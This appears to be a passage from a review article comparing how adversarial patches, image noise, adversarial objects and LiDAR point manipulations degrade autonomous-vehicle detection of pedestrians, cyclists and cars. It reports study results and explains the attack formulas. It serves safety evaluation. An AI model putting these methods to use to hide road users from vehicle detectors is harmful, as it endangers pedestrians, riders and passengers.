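# Adversarial robustness of road-user detection in autonomous vehicles: pedestrians, cyclists and others compared

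## How a vehicle detects road users and how an attack makes it fail

An autonomous vehicle can only steer around road users, from pedestrians to cars, that its software has detected. The software uses an object detector, a neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score. The data come from cameras, LiDAR or both. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points.

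Detectors make mistakes on their own, but people can also cause mistakes through an adversarial attack, which is a change to the input or the scene chosen to make a model fail. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) dates the first such attacks on modern object detectors to 2017. A detector's adversarial robustness is how well it performs under attack, and it may differ from one type of road user to another.

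Unequal robustness matters because a collision harms some road users much more than others. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) reported in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). More than half of the dead were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, who are called vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them to protect them. Motorcyclists alone made up nearly a third. WHO's figures for 2021, in *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (2023), are more detailed. Pedestrians made up 23% of deaths that year, riders of powered two- and three-wheelers 21%, cyclists 6%, and users of e-scooters and similar devices 3%.

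### One camera frame

A camera frame reaches the detector as a grid of pixel values, usually scaled to a fixed size (640 by 640 for the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested). The backbone, which is the first and largest part of the network, turns this grid into features, numbers that record how strongly each region of the image matches patterns the network learned in training. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers detect larger shapes such as a wheel or a leg.

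The detector uses the features to produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) groups detectors by how they produce these boxes. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which is fast. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them, which is usually more accurate. Some detectors adjust predefined box shapes, called anchors, while others predict an object's centre and dimensions directly.

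The detector then gives each candidate box a confidence score. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending driving detectors against patches, uses a common formula that multiplies the box's objectness (the estimated probability that it contains any object) by the probability of its most likely class. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a pedestrian probability of 0.8 gets a confidence of 0.72.

The detector discards every box whose confidence score is below a threshold. An object's detection margin is how far its score is above that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a car scores 0.92 and a cyclist scores 0.55. An attack that lowers both scores by 0.2 removes the cyclist from the output but not the car.

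Several of the surviving boxes usually cover the same object. Most detectors built on convolutional neural networks (CNNs) remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, as *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) notes, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest. YOLO26, a recent member of the YOLO family of fast one-stage detectors, can also skip this step, because one of its two output heads is trained to output a single box per object. The final list goes to the software that tracks objects and plans the vehicle's path. A pedestrian can be missing from that list because the candidate box was weak, its score was too low, or it was deleted as a duplicate of a neighbour's box.

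### One LiDAR sweep

A LiDAR sweep is a list of points in space, dense on a nearby car and sparse on anything far away. Because the points are irregularly spaced, most current detectors first sort them into a grid. The cells are either voxels, which are small 3D boxes, or pillars. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detection in autonomous vehicles, describes pillars as vertical columns that merge the height dimension.

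CenterPoint, a voxel detector that many later studies attack, illustrates the remaining detection steps. *FOMO-3D* (2026), which uses CenterPoint as a component, describes them. The detector fills the voxels with the current sweep and a few past ones, then runs a convolutional backbone over them to produce a bird's-eye feature map at an eighth of the original resolution. One output head turns this map into a heatmap for each class, in which each cell holds the probability that an object of that class is present. Another head predicts the centre, dimensions, heading and velocity of the box for each cell. Peaks in the "cyclist" heatmap become cyclist boxes, again subject to a threshold.

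The threshold varies a good deal. Liang and colleagues use 0.5 for ordinary camera detectors and 0.3 for those that match image regions to a text prompt. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, write that planning software typically accepts boxes down to 0.10 or 0.15 to lose few real objects. A pedestrian whose score an attack lowers to 0.2 would therefore be missed at either of Liang's thresholds but detected at those typical of planning software. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Oksuz and colleagues, who argue that a deployed detector must be judged at its operating threshold. When they trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another, its errors at that threshold were mostly missed objects.

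### Which road users the datasets label

A standard detector can report only the classes labelled in its training data. *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users* (Katare, Noguero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two large driving datasets behind much of the research, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, both label vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The paper's own tests on nuScenes add motorcyclists as a separate class. Vehicles and pedestrians dominate such datasets, while cyclists, motorcyclists and especially people with impaired mobility appear much less often.

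Researchers then regroup the labels to suit their question, which loses some detail. Chandorkar and colleagues pool pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists into one "safety critical" group and compare it with cars, so their results for that group cannot show whether detection dropped more for cyclists or for pedestrians. Liang and colleagues test only for "person", on images that contain exactly one person.

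### How to score a detector, with and without an attack

Most of the scores are based on precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. If there are 100 cyclists on a road and the detector reports 80, 70 of them correctly, its precision is 87.5% and its recall is 70%.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | The area that the predicted and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together | Two boxes of 100 pixels share 60: 60/140 = 0.43 |
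| Average precision (AP) | Precision for one class, averaged over rising levels of recall as one goes down the list from the most confident box | Two real pedestrians; the ranked boxes are right, wrong, right: (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, or 83 |
| mAP | The mean of the APs of all classes | Car 80, pedestrian 60, cyclist 40: mAP 60 |
| Miss rate | The share of real objects that the detector fails to find | It finds 70 of 100 cyclists: 30% |
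| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of attacked objects or images on which the attack achieves its aim | The attack hides 35 of those 70 cyclists: 50% |
| Absolute drop | The score before the attack minus the score after it | Cyclist AP falls from 40 to 20: 20 points |
| Relative drop | The absolute drop divided by the score before the attack | The same fall: 50% |

A box normally counts as right if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5, so the box in the first row would be a failure even though it touches the object.

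The choice between absolute and relative drop can decide who seems worse off. A car class that falls from 80 to 60 also loses 20 points, exactly as many as the cyclists, but only a quarter of its score where they lose half. And mAP can bury the matter altogether: if the cyclists' AP halves while the other two classes in the table stay put, mAP moves from 60 to 53.3, a relative drop of 11%. (Measures built to compare groups fairly are a subject of their own.)

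ASR needs the most care because each study uses its own definition of success. Winter and colleagues found one attack paper that required an IoU above 0.3 and another that required 0.5 plus a confidence threshold that varied by detector. They conclude that direct comparison between papers is impossible. Studies also differ in which cases they count. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects that the detector already missed on clean data, and count a success when the detector gives the wrong class or a confidence below 0.15. Raising that cut-off to 0.25 increases the average ASR of one attack, which shifts LiDAR points, from 70.2% to 74.2% with no change in the attack. A patch could hide a person just by covering part of them, so Liang and colleagues count only images in which the detector still finds the person behind a plain grey square of the same size.

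These corrections isolate the attack's effect, which is right for comparing attacks, but they don't measure the risk to a person on the road. Of the 100 cyclists in the table, the detector missed 30 without an attack, and the attack hid 35 of the other 70. The ASR is therefore 50%, but the detector now misses 65% of the cyclists. The two figures can differ widely for a class with many clean misses.

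### What makes a change adversarial

Random noise rarely does much to a good detector. An adversarial change does, because the attacker searches for it. Training a detector means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L, a number that measures how wrong its output is for an image x with true labels y. The attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image instead, looking for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. Winter and colleagues give the standard form:

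max over δ of L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition on the right limits the change in any pixel value to ε, the perturbation budget. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, a pixel of 120 can take any value from 112 to 128, a change a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, adds images altered in this way to the training data.

A detector's loss typically has three parts, and an attack can target each of them. The objectness part rises when the detector mistakes a real object for background. The localisation part rises as the predicted box moves away from the object's true position. The classification part is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gives to the true class. For a cyclist, it is 0.22 when the detector gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 when that probability falls to 0.1.

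Budgets are less comparable than the formula suggests. In one attack that Winter and colleagues examined, ε strictly limits the total change in the finished image, but in another it limits only the change made at each step of the search. A third attack, run with ε = 5, produced changes of 7. Two papers that both report ε = 5 may therefore have tested attacks of different strength.

Other attacks have different kinds of budget. In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area. Liang and colleagues use a square patch whose side is half the shorter side of the person's box. If the box is 60 pixels wide and 160 tall, the patch covers about 9% of it and leaves the head and limbs visible. In attacks on LiDAR data, the attacker adds, removes or shifts points, and the budget limits how many points are changed or how far they are moved.

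### What an attack can achieve, and who can carry it out

The outcome that matters most for a pedestrian is vanishing, in which the detector returns no box for them. In a mislabelling attack, the box remains but the class is wrong, so the vehicle may expect a cyclist to move like a pedestrian. Fabrication adds objects that don't exist, and a car may brake for them. An attack can also shift the boxes. Winter and colleagues describe one that raises the confidence of badly placed candidates until non-maximum suppression keeps them and deletes the good ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, also lists hiding and creating objects among attackers' goals.

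One patch can produce several of these outcomes. Liang and colleagues trained a separate patch against each of eleven models. Against YOLO11s, a small one-stage detector, the patch succeeded on 78.3% of the test images they counted, nearly always by removing the box entirely, which happened on 72.8% of the images. Against the smaller version of Grounding DINO, a detector guided by text prompts, the patch succeeded on 62.1% of street images from Waymo, but the box disappeared on only 8.8%. In most of the other successes, the box landed elsewhere in the picture, and in the rest it landed on the patch.

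Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box potentially more dangerous than a missing one, because later software can notice that a box is missing but not that it is in the wrong place. That holds for their test, where every image contains one person. On a real street, an empty stretch of road is normal, so the output doesn't show whether the detector has missed someone.

An attack's effect depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute directly which input changes raise the loss. A black-box attacker has neither. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes two alternatives for black-box attackers, which are querying the model and observing its outputs, or building the attack on a substitute model and hoping that it transfers to the real one. In the LiDAR tests of Chandorkar and colleagues,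 the black-box attack typically lowered AP by less than 2.6%, far less than the white-box attacks did. They take this as evidence that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but they tried only one. White-box results are better read as a stress test of the detector than as a prediction of what an attacker without access to the model could do on the road.

Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack alters the sensor data, so on a working vehicle the attacker would have to intercept it before it reaches the detector. A physical attack alters the scene, with a printed pattern, a marked sign or a projected light, and needs no access to the vehicle, but it has to keep working as angle, distance and lighting change. Many studies of physical attacks only simulate these changes. Liang and colleagues varied the rotation and brightness of their patches during training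 but pasted them into existing photographs, so their percentages were measured on edited images, not on people wearing printed shirts.

### Who hides whom

Most research on hiding people from detectors studies people who wear the pattern themselves. They choose to be hidden, perhaps to evade surveillance cameras, and they are the first at risk if a car's detector also misses them.

An attacker can also hide another road user from the detector. Winter and colleagues list patches that work without touching the object they hide, faint patches in the background of an image, and perturbations spread over the whole frame. A pedestrian or cyclist hidden in any of these ways has not consented to it and may have no way of knowing. The same is true of people in a car that someone else has marked. When an attack makes the detector report objects that don't exist, it endangers the passengers of the braking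 vehicle and whoever is close behind it, who may well be a motorcyclist.

The technical measures do not record this difference. The ASR counts a hidden person as one success whether they put on the shirt themselves or a stranger altered the scene around them. Results for worn patterns also apply mainly to pedestrians and riders, because someone has to wear the pattern, while an attack on the whole frame or the whole point cloud can affect every road user in view at once.

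## Attacks on camera detection of pedestrians, riders and vehicles

In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) used patterns printed on posters and clothes to hide people from YOLOv2, a common camera detector and an early member of the YOLO family. The patterns lower the detector's objectness scores and were trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Much of the study measured how well such patterns transfer to other detectors, datasets and classes of object.

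Attackers can also add faint noise to the whole image or place a separate object in the scene that disrupts the detection of nearby objects.

### Patterns on clothing and vehicles

*DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defending against patch attacks, writes the attacked image in roughly this form:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is the pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker searches for the p that minimizes the target's average confidence score over many images, so that one pattern works on different streets and in different poses.

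A detector scores each candidate box using features that draw on a wide area of the image. A pattern that produces very strong features can outweigh those from the person's head and legs, even when both are visible. Some patches work without touching the person, and *DetectorGuard* notes that earlier attacks succeeded even with patches far away.

Vehicles offer more surface for an adversarial pattern than people do. *TACO* (2024) describes a camouflage for trucks that cut the AP of YOLOv8 to about 1 out of 100 on images not used to develop the pattern. It also worked well on Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, and on earlier YOLO versions. The trucks were computer models in a game engine, so the result does not show how well the camouflage would work on a real truck in the rain.

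A printed pattern works only while the camera has a clear view of it, and people can see it too. Noise attacks avoid both problems, but the attacker needs access to the image data.

### Faint noise over the whole image

A noise attack changes every pixel slightly, and together these changes can have a large effect. Suppose a simplified detector scores a frame for "pedestrian" by multiplying each of its 640 × 640 × 3 colour values (about 1.2 million numbers between 0 and 1) by a weight of 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adding the results. Random noise of 8/255 per value mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.003. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each value by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the score, so nothing cancels out and the score falls by 3.9. Real detectors are far more complicated, but they respond to tiny changes similarly enough that the method works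 on them too.

Because the noise depends on the detector's exact weights, it can fail when the detector or the image changes. Winter and colleagues tried TOG, an older attack, on two implementations of the same detector, YOLOv3. It cut mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the implementation the noise was made for, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the other. A newer attack, AFOG, cut the mAP of DETR, an early transformer-based detector, from 80.3 to 13.2, but resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions brought it back to 66.6. (In a transformer, every part of the image can influence every other part directly, while a CNN builds up its features from small neighbourhoods.)

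A study published in February 2026 ran four recent attacks with public code on seven detectors in its main benchmark. All seven detectors were trained on COCO, and the test images came from VOC2007, an older set of everyday photographs. OSFD weakens the features a detector relies on most and strengthens the ones around them, without aiming for a particular error. CAA and EBAD try to change the labels detectors give to objects, and CAA does so partly by exploiting which objects usually appear together. PhantomSponges applies the same noise pattern to every image to make detectors report objects that don't exist.

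The table shows what percentage of its mAP each detector lost. A range covers versions of the attack that came from different source detectors.

| Detector | Backbone | mAP before attack | OSFD | CAA | EBAD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | CNN | 75.8 | 67–91 | 92 | 69–75 | 16 |
| Faster R-CNN | CNN | 79.3 | 90–96 | 96 | 67–73 | 17 |
| FCOS | CNN | 78.9 | 89–97 | 41 | 36–39 | 19 |
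| DETR | CNN, then a transformer | 80.3 | 90–93 | 55 | 47–54 | 18 |
| Mask R-CNN | Transformer | 86.9 | 78–99 | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| YOLOX | CNN | 87.5 | 70–84 | 11 | 11–12 | 19 |
| DINO | Transformer | 89.6 | 15–40 | 4 | 4–5 | 2 |

The version of OSFD built on Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's mAP by 96%. DINO, a more recent transformer detector, lost between 15% and 40% of its mAP to OSFD and less than 5% to each of the other attacks.

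The comparison is not quite fair, because Winter and colleagues built the attacks on YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and, for one version of OSFD, Mask R-CNN, while DINO faced only attacks transferred from other detectors. This explains at most part of the gap, since FCOS, DETR and YOLOX also faced only transferred attacks, and OSFD still cut their mAP by 70% to 97%. The transformer design can't fully explain the gap either. Mask R-CNN had a transformer backbone in these tests, and the versions of OSFD built on other detectors cut its mAP by 78% to 86%.

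DINO had the best score before the attack. The version of OSFD that damaged it most was built on Mask R-CNN, which has a smaller backbone of the same type, the closest match to DINO's. An attack built on DINO itself would probably do much more damage. The benchmark contains no such attack, so DINO's 15% to 40% loss is for an attacker without access to the model.

The drop in mAP also overstates how many objects a detector misses, because false boxes lower mAP too. Winter and colleagues therefore separately measured the share of real objects that each detector still found and labelled correctly. Under the most damaging version of OSFD, that share fell from 90% to 24% for Faster R-CNN and from 97% to 79% for DINO. Even DINO therefore missed or mislabelled 21% of objects, up from 3%, which is serious if they include pedestrians.

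The attacks also differ in how visible their changes are. LPIPS is designed to match how different two images look to people, and a higher score means a greater difference. OSFD changed pixel values by at most 7 of 255 levels but scored 0.19 (for the version built on YOLOv3), while EBAD changed them by up to 10 levels and scored 0.11. CAA, at the strength in the table, scored 0.31, and Winter and colleagues found visible artefacts at scores above 0.3.

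The benchmark omits patches and vanishing attacks, both of which matter a great deal on the road. Winter and colleagues left out patches because a patch has a size and a shape and can't be measured on the same scale as faint noise, and vanishing attacks because no recent one had public code. The high losses in the table therefore come from attacks that mislabel objects, invent them or cause errors of any kind, and none was designed to make a pedestrian disappear.

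### Which classes resist noise best

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested Faster R-CNN against universal perturbations, which are single noise patterns that an attacker adds to every image. For each of five COCO classes, they computed a separate perturbation designed to make the detector miss that class, and raised its strength step by step. Persons were the most resistant, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. Noise too faint for people to notice hid the other four classes in most images, but not persons.

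This is good news for pedestrians, but the evidence is weak. Teli and Oh counted an image as resistant if the detector still found at least one object of the class, so a photograph of six people counts as resistant even if the detector misses five of them. This favours people over stop signs, because people appear in groups more often. Their other measure, the average number of objects still found per image, has the same bias.

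Teli and Oh also tested on images from the detector's own training data, to have plenty of correct detections to start from, but detectors tend to be unusually confident on such images. Part of the ranking depended on the procedure. Persons came first every time, but stop signs rose from last place to second on the first measure when Teli and Oh gave the search more steps instead of more strength.

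### Objects that hide their neighbours

Most physical attacks require the attacker to put something on the road user they want to hide. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) developed an object that disrupts detection of a vehicle by standing beside it, without touching it. The paper was first released as *The Meeseeks Mesh* and renamed for a 2026 conference.

The attack targets bird's-eye-view detectors, which merge images from several cameras around the car into an overhead map of the surroundings. The search adjusts the object's shape and colours to lower the detector's confidence where the vehicles are and to push the predicted boxes away from their true positions. It is also meant to change the whole overhead map, so that errors appear elsewhere in the scene. Since the object is a 3D model, Li and colleagues could insert it into all six camera views of a nuScenes scene with the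 right perspective, and partly hide it behind objects in front of it.

An object of any colour beside a car can block the view of the car, so as a control they inserted a plain grey cylinder in the same place. The table gives their results for three detectors, with scores out of 100. The vehicle figures come from the supplement by Li and colleagues.

| Detector | mAP, no object | mAP, plain object | mAP, adversarial object | Vehicle AP, plain object | Vehicle AP, adversarial object |
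|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 30.9 | 27.5 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 7.3 |
| BEVDet4D | 31.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 | 8.5 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 29.7 | 15.4 |

Compared with the plain object, the adversarial one cut vehicle AP by 64% on BEVDet, 61% on BEVDet4D and 48% on BEVFormer, so blocking the view explains only a small part of the loss. Nearly all of the effect came from the object's colours. In a separate test on BEVDet, optimising only the shape lowered mAP by about one point, while optimising only the colours lowered it by almost thirteen.

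Li and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely too heavily on context, meaning which objects usually appear together. The control shows that the pattern matters but doesn't prove this explanation, because a strong pattern could also change the detector's features for the neighbouring car without any learned link between the two.

The attack is aimed at vehicles, but judging by Li and colleagues' own results, it seems to have impaired detection of other classes too. The first version of their paper said it had little effect on the rest of the scene. On BEVFormer, vehicle AP fell by 14.3 points and mAP by 14.2. Because mAP is a plain average over the ten nuScenes classes, the non-vehicle classes, including pedestrians, must also have lost about 14 points on average. Their average loss was at least 8 points on BEVDet and at least 4 on BEVDet4D, even if bicycles and motorcycles are counted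 as vehicles.

Some of that loss may come from false pedestrian detections rather than missed pedestrians. The object made for BEVFormer developed a texture that resembles pedestrians, and in a physical test BEVDet detected the printed object as two people.

Results for individual classes are scarce. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that BEVDet under attack had an AP of 28.7 for pedestrians, 15.3 for cars, 3.4 for trucks and 45.1 for barriers. They do not give the APs from before the attack, so although pedestrians had a higher AP than cars, these figures do not show how much either class lost.

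The attack has practical limits. In the main tests, each scene held up to fifteen of the objects, placed right next to vehicles. With a single object at a random spot, BEVDet lost only 17.5% of vehicles, rising to 79.3% with ten objects. (Unlike those in the table, these figures do not account for other things in the scene blocking the view of the object.) The attack was also less effective on vehicles near the car with the cameras. According to Li and colleagues, BEVDet lost 37% of the vehicles within 20 metres, 78% of those between 20 and 40 metres, and 93% of those beyond that.

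The object also transfers unevenly between detectors. The one made for BEVDet cut BEVFormer's vehicle AP from 28.0 to 20.6, while the one made for BEVFormer itself cut it to 10.1. Printed versions worked in front of a real camera, where they shifted boxes, removed them or added false ones. But Li and colleagues found them weaker than the digital versions, mainly because printing changes the colours, and they report the physical results as example scenes without success rates.

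### Whether a second sensor helps

The object misleads camera detectors mainly through its colours, so LiDAR should be much harder to mislead with it. Many vehicles combine cameras and LiDAR partly for this reason, but the protection depends on how the software combines them. Most current fusion models merge features from both sensors early and detect objects from the merged features, so corrupted camera features can cause detection errors even when the LiDAR data are untouched.

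Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-LiDAR models and one camera-only model by changing only the camera images. They first measured which parts of the image each model was sensitive to. Some models were sensitive only to the objects themselves, but two were also sensitive to the background, so a patch on the road could hide nearby objects, including pedestrians.

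A patch on the target object worked on every model and lowered the object's confidence score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. An object with that score would be discarded at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, but narrowly kept at the 0.10 or 0.15 that Chandorkar and colleagues consider typical of planning software. The patch on the background worked only on the two sensitive models, where it cut mAP from 82.4 to 35.3. Cheng and colleagues show one street scene in which a patch on the road made one fusion model miss nearby objects but did not affect another. Adding a second sensor can therefore protect bystanders from some attacks, but doesn't guarantee that protection.

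Thermal cameras are another possible defence, because people stand out by their body heat in the dark and a printed pattern doesn't normally change that. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng et al., 2026) presents clothing that alters how the wearer appears to visible-light and thermal cameras at once. It is meant to work from all around, whereas earlier patches of this sort worked only within about 30 degrees to either side.

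Zhu and colleagues tested the clothing on detectors that combine the two images at an early, middle or late stage, and on a pair of detectors that run independently. On average, it hid 99.6% of pedestrians in simulation and 71.0% in the real world. The attackers had full access to these detectors. The researchers also counted a pedestrian as hidden once the detection score fell below the high threshold of 0.6. The same pedestrians scored above 0.85 in ordinary clothes. A drop to 0.59 would count as a success, but planning software with a threshold of 0.15 would still react to the person. The 71% therefore probably overstates the risk for a vehicle with such a low threshold.

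An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, within microseconds, instead of taking frames. This faster response is attractive for detecting pedestrians, because a car at 60 km/h travels about half a metre between two frames of an ordinary camera. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, showed that printed clothing can defeat detection with these cameras too. They attacked the RVT detector, again with full access, and then filmed people in the finished clothes.

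Here the threshold made an enormous difference:

| Confidence threshold | Sequences with no detection, indoors | Sequences with no detection, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 1.4% |

A very low threshold almost cancels the attack, but it also lets through many false boxes. The detector performed poorly even without the attack. Indoors, at the 0.25 threshold, its AP was only 14.5 and 18.0 for people in two sets of ordinary clothes, compared with 0 for the adversarial ones. Lin and colleagues give no outdoor results for ordinary clothes, so some of the 46% may be sequences in which the detector would have missed the person in ordinary clothes too.

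In their simulations, a pattern on the legs alone hid the person in 21.9% of sequences, compared with 4.7% for the upper body and 1.2% for the arms. This suggests that the detector relies most on the legs, which move a lot when a person walks. An event camera records movement.

### Few tests on cyclists and motorcyclists

Attacks designed to hide cyclists or motorcyclists are hard to find. Of the vanishing attacks that Winter and colleagues review, five hide people with patterned clothes or printed patches, one hides cars from drones, and none targets riders. Among the newer studies, *TACO* is about trucks, Li and colleagues target vehicles, and both Zhu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues test pedestrians.

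Teli and Oh came closest to testing riders' vehicles, but they kept only the two vehicle classes with the most examples, cars and trucks, and dropped bicycles, motorcycles and buses. A shortage of data can't have been the reason, because COCO has 3,252 training samples for bicycles and 3,502 for motorcycles, and they kept stop signs, which have only 1,734.

These attacks can also impair the detection of riders, even though none has targeted them. When Li and colleagues placed ten of their adversarial objects at random in each scene, BEVDet's mAP over all ten nuScenes classes fell to 3.4, from 21.5 with ten plain objects. An average that low means few of the classes, which include bicycles and motorcycles, can have kept a usable score.

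It is harder to predict from the pedestrian results how well a worn pattern would hide a rider. COCO has no cyclist class, so it labels the person and the bicycle in separate boxes. If a detector is trained on these labels, a patterned jacket might hide the person but not the bicycle, and the car would still detect something to avoid. nuScenes puts the rider and the bicycle in one box. With a detector trained on those labels, the jacket might hide both, or the wheels might be enough for the detector to find them. None of these studies tested which would happen.

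## Attacks on LiDAR detection: losses for cars and for vulnerable road users

Researchers have rarely tested camera attacks on cyclists or motorcyclists, but two recent LiDAR studies ran the same attacks on cars and vulnerable road users. Both found that the attacks usually reduce detection of vulnerable road users more than detection of cars. The size of the difference, and occasionally which group is affected more, depends on how the detector sorts points into cells and on whether the attack moves, adds or removes points.

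### Voxels and pillars

*Improving the 3D detector by introducing Voxel2Pillar feature encoding* (2024) uses cells of a typical size for the Waymo dataset, 10 by 10 cm on the ground. A voxel is 20 cm high and a pillar 6 metres, so one pillar replaces a stack of 30 voxels. A pedestrian 1.8 metres tall fills nine layers of voxels but only one layer of pillars, so with pillars, height information has to come from the numbers that describe each pillar's contents.

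Most voxel detectors get these numbers by averaging. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, give the usual formula for a voxel V that contains N points p₁ to p_N:

f_V = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

PointPillars, the best-known pillar detector, describes each point by its position, its reflected intensity, and its distances from the pillar's centre and from the points' average position within the pillar. A small network turns these values into features, and PointPillars keeps the highest value of each feature for each pillar.

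If an attack moves a point within its voxel, the average position of the voxel's points changes slightly, or not at all if another point moves equally far in the opposite direction. Moving a point into the next voxel can have a larger effect, because it may change which voxels are occupied, and the detector partly relies on this to recognise shapes. In a pillar grid, only horizontal moves can change which pillars are occupied.

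Added points can fill voxels that were empty. In a pillar, they mix with all the other points above the same patch of ground, and because PointPillars keeps only the highest value of each feature, one added point can outweigh many real ones. Removing points can empty a voxel that held only one or two, while a pillar is more likely to have some left.

Merging the height dimension doesn't by itself make pedestrians harder to detect. On unattacked nuScenes data, the pillar detector in *PillarNeXt* (2023), which merges height, detected pedestrians at least as well as an otherwise identical voxel detector.

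### Four detectors under five attacks

Chandorkar and colleagues compared two voxel detectors with two pillar detectors. The older designs are CenterPoint, which uses voxels, and PointPillars. FocalFormer3D also uses voxels and adds a transformer to detect objects that the first pass missed. PillarNeSt combines pillars with a large backbone pretrained on other data.

The main attack and a second one, labeled NE in the paper, move points. A third attack adds points, a fourth removes them, and the fifth, the black-box attack, applies a universal noise pattern. The table gives the relative drop in AP on nuScenes, in percent, first for cars and then for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as a group.

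| Detector | Moving points | Moving points (NE) | Adding points | Removing points | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels) | 65.5 / 85.8 | 16.6 / 41.9 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels) | 38.9 / 81.5 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
| PillarNeSt (pillars) | 20.2 / 38.9 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
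| PointPillars (pillars) | 10.0 / 23.9 | 8.6 / 26.1 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

Excluding the black-box attack, which had almost no effect, detection performance fell more for vulnerable road users than for cars in 14 of 16 comparisons. The relative loss for vulnerable road users was typically about twice that for cars.

Both exceptions involve PointPillars. When the attack added points, PointPillars lost 85.4% of its AP on cars and 36.5% on the vulnerable group. Its loss on cars was unusually large compared with the other three detectors, which lost between 3.9% and 32.2%, while its loss on the vulnerable group was ordinary. So the reversal doesn't mean that PointPillars is especially robust at detecting pedestrians or riders.

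The figure for vulnerable road users may also mostly reflect pedestrians and motorcyclists rather than cyclists. In *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, PointPillars had an AP of only 1 out of 100 for bicycles before any attack. If the version that Chandorkar and colleagues trained was similarly weak, an attack could hardly lower its AP for bicycles any further.

The results on Waymo are less uniform. When points were moved, the voxel detectors CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D lost 91.0% and 88.5% of their AP on cars, but PillarNeSt lost only 18.6% and PointPillars 9.4%. At least one of the two voxel detectors lost 61.1% on vulnerable road users, much less than either lost on cars.

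The datasets' scoring rules may be part of the explanation. On nuScenes, a box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, whichever way the box points. Waymo's standard rule requires an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. A car is long and narrow, so a box that points the wrong way overlaps the real car much less and can count as a miss. A pedestrian's box is almost square, and a square rotated about its centre always has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the original.

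Among the objects that the detectors still found on nuScenes, the attacks disturbed the estimated heading more than the size or position. This matters because planning software uses the heading to predict where a cyclist or car will go next.

Most of the errors were missed objects, not false boxes. FocalFormer3D missed many objects when the attack moved points, even though it takes a second look to reduce misses. Chandorkar and colleagues think this is because its transformer lets disturbed points in one place affect the detection of an object far away.

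They also measured how far confidence scores fell, and these drops did not match the drops in AP. When the attack moved points, CenterPoint's confidence fell by 41.8% for cars but only 15.5% for the vulnerable group, even though the vulnerable group's AP fell further. This may be because the vulnerable group had smaller detection margins to begin with, or because objects that vanish completely leave no score to include in the average.

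Objects within 20 metres of the vehicle were harder to hide than those further away in most combinations of detector and attack, but the attacks that moved points worked about equally well at all distances up to 50 metres. A detector that misses a pedestrian at 15 metres leaves the car very little time to brake.

In its summary, *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), the Bergische Universität Wuppertal team writes that pedestrians and cyclists "collapse first". The nuScenes results mostly support this for vulnerable road users as a group.

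### Three times as vulnerable?

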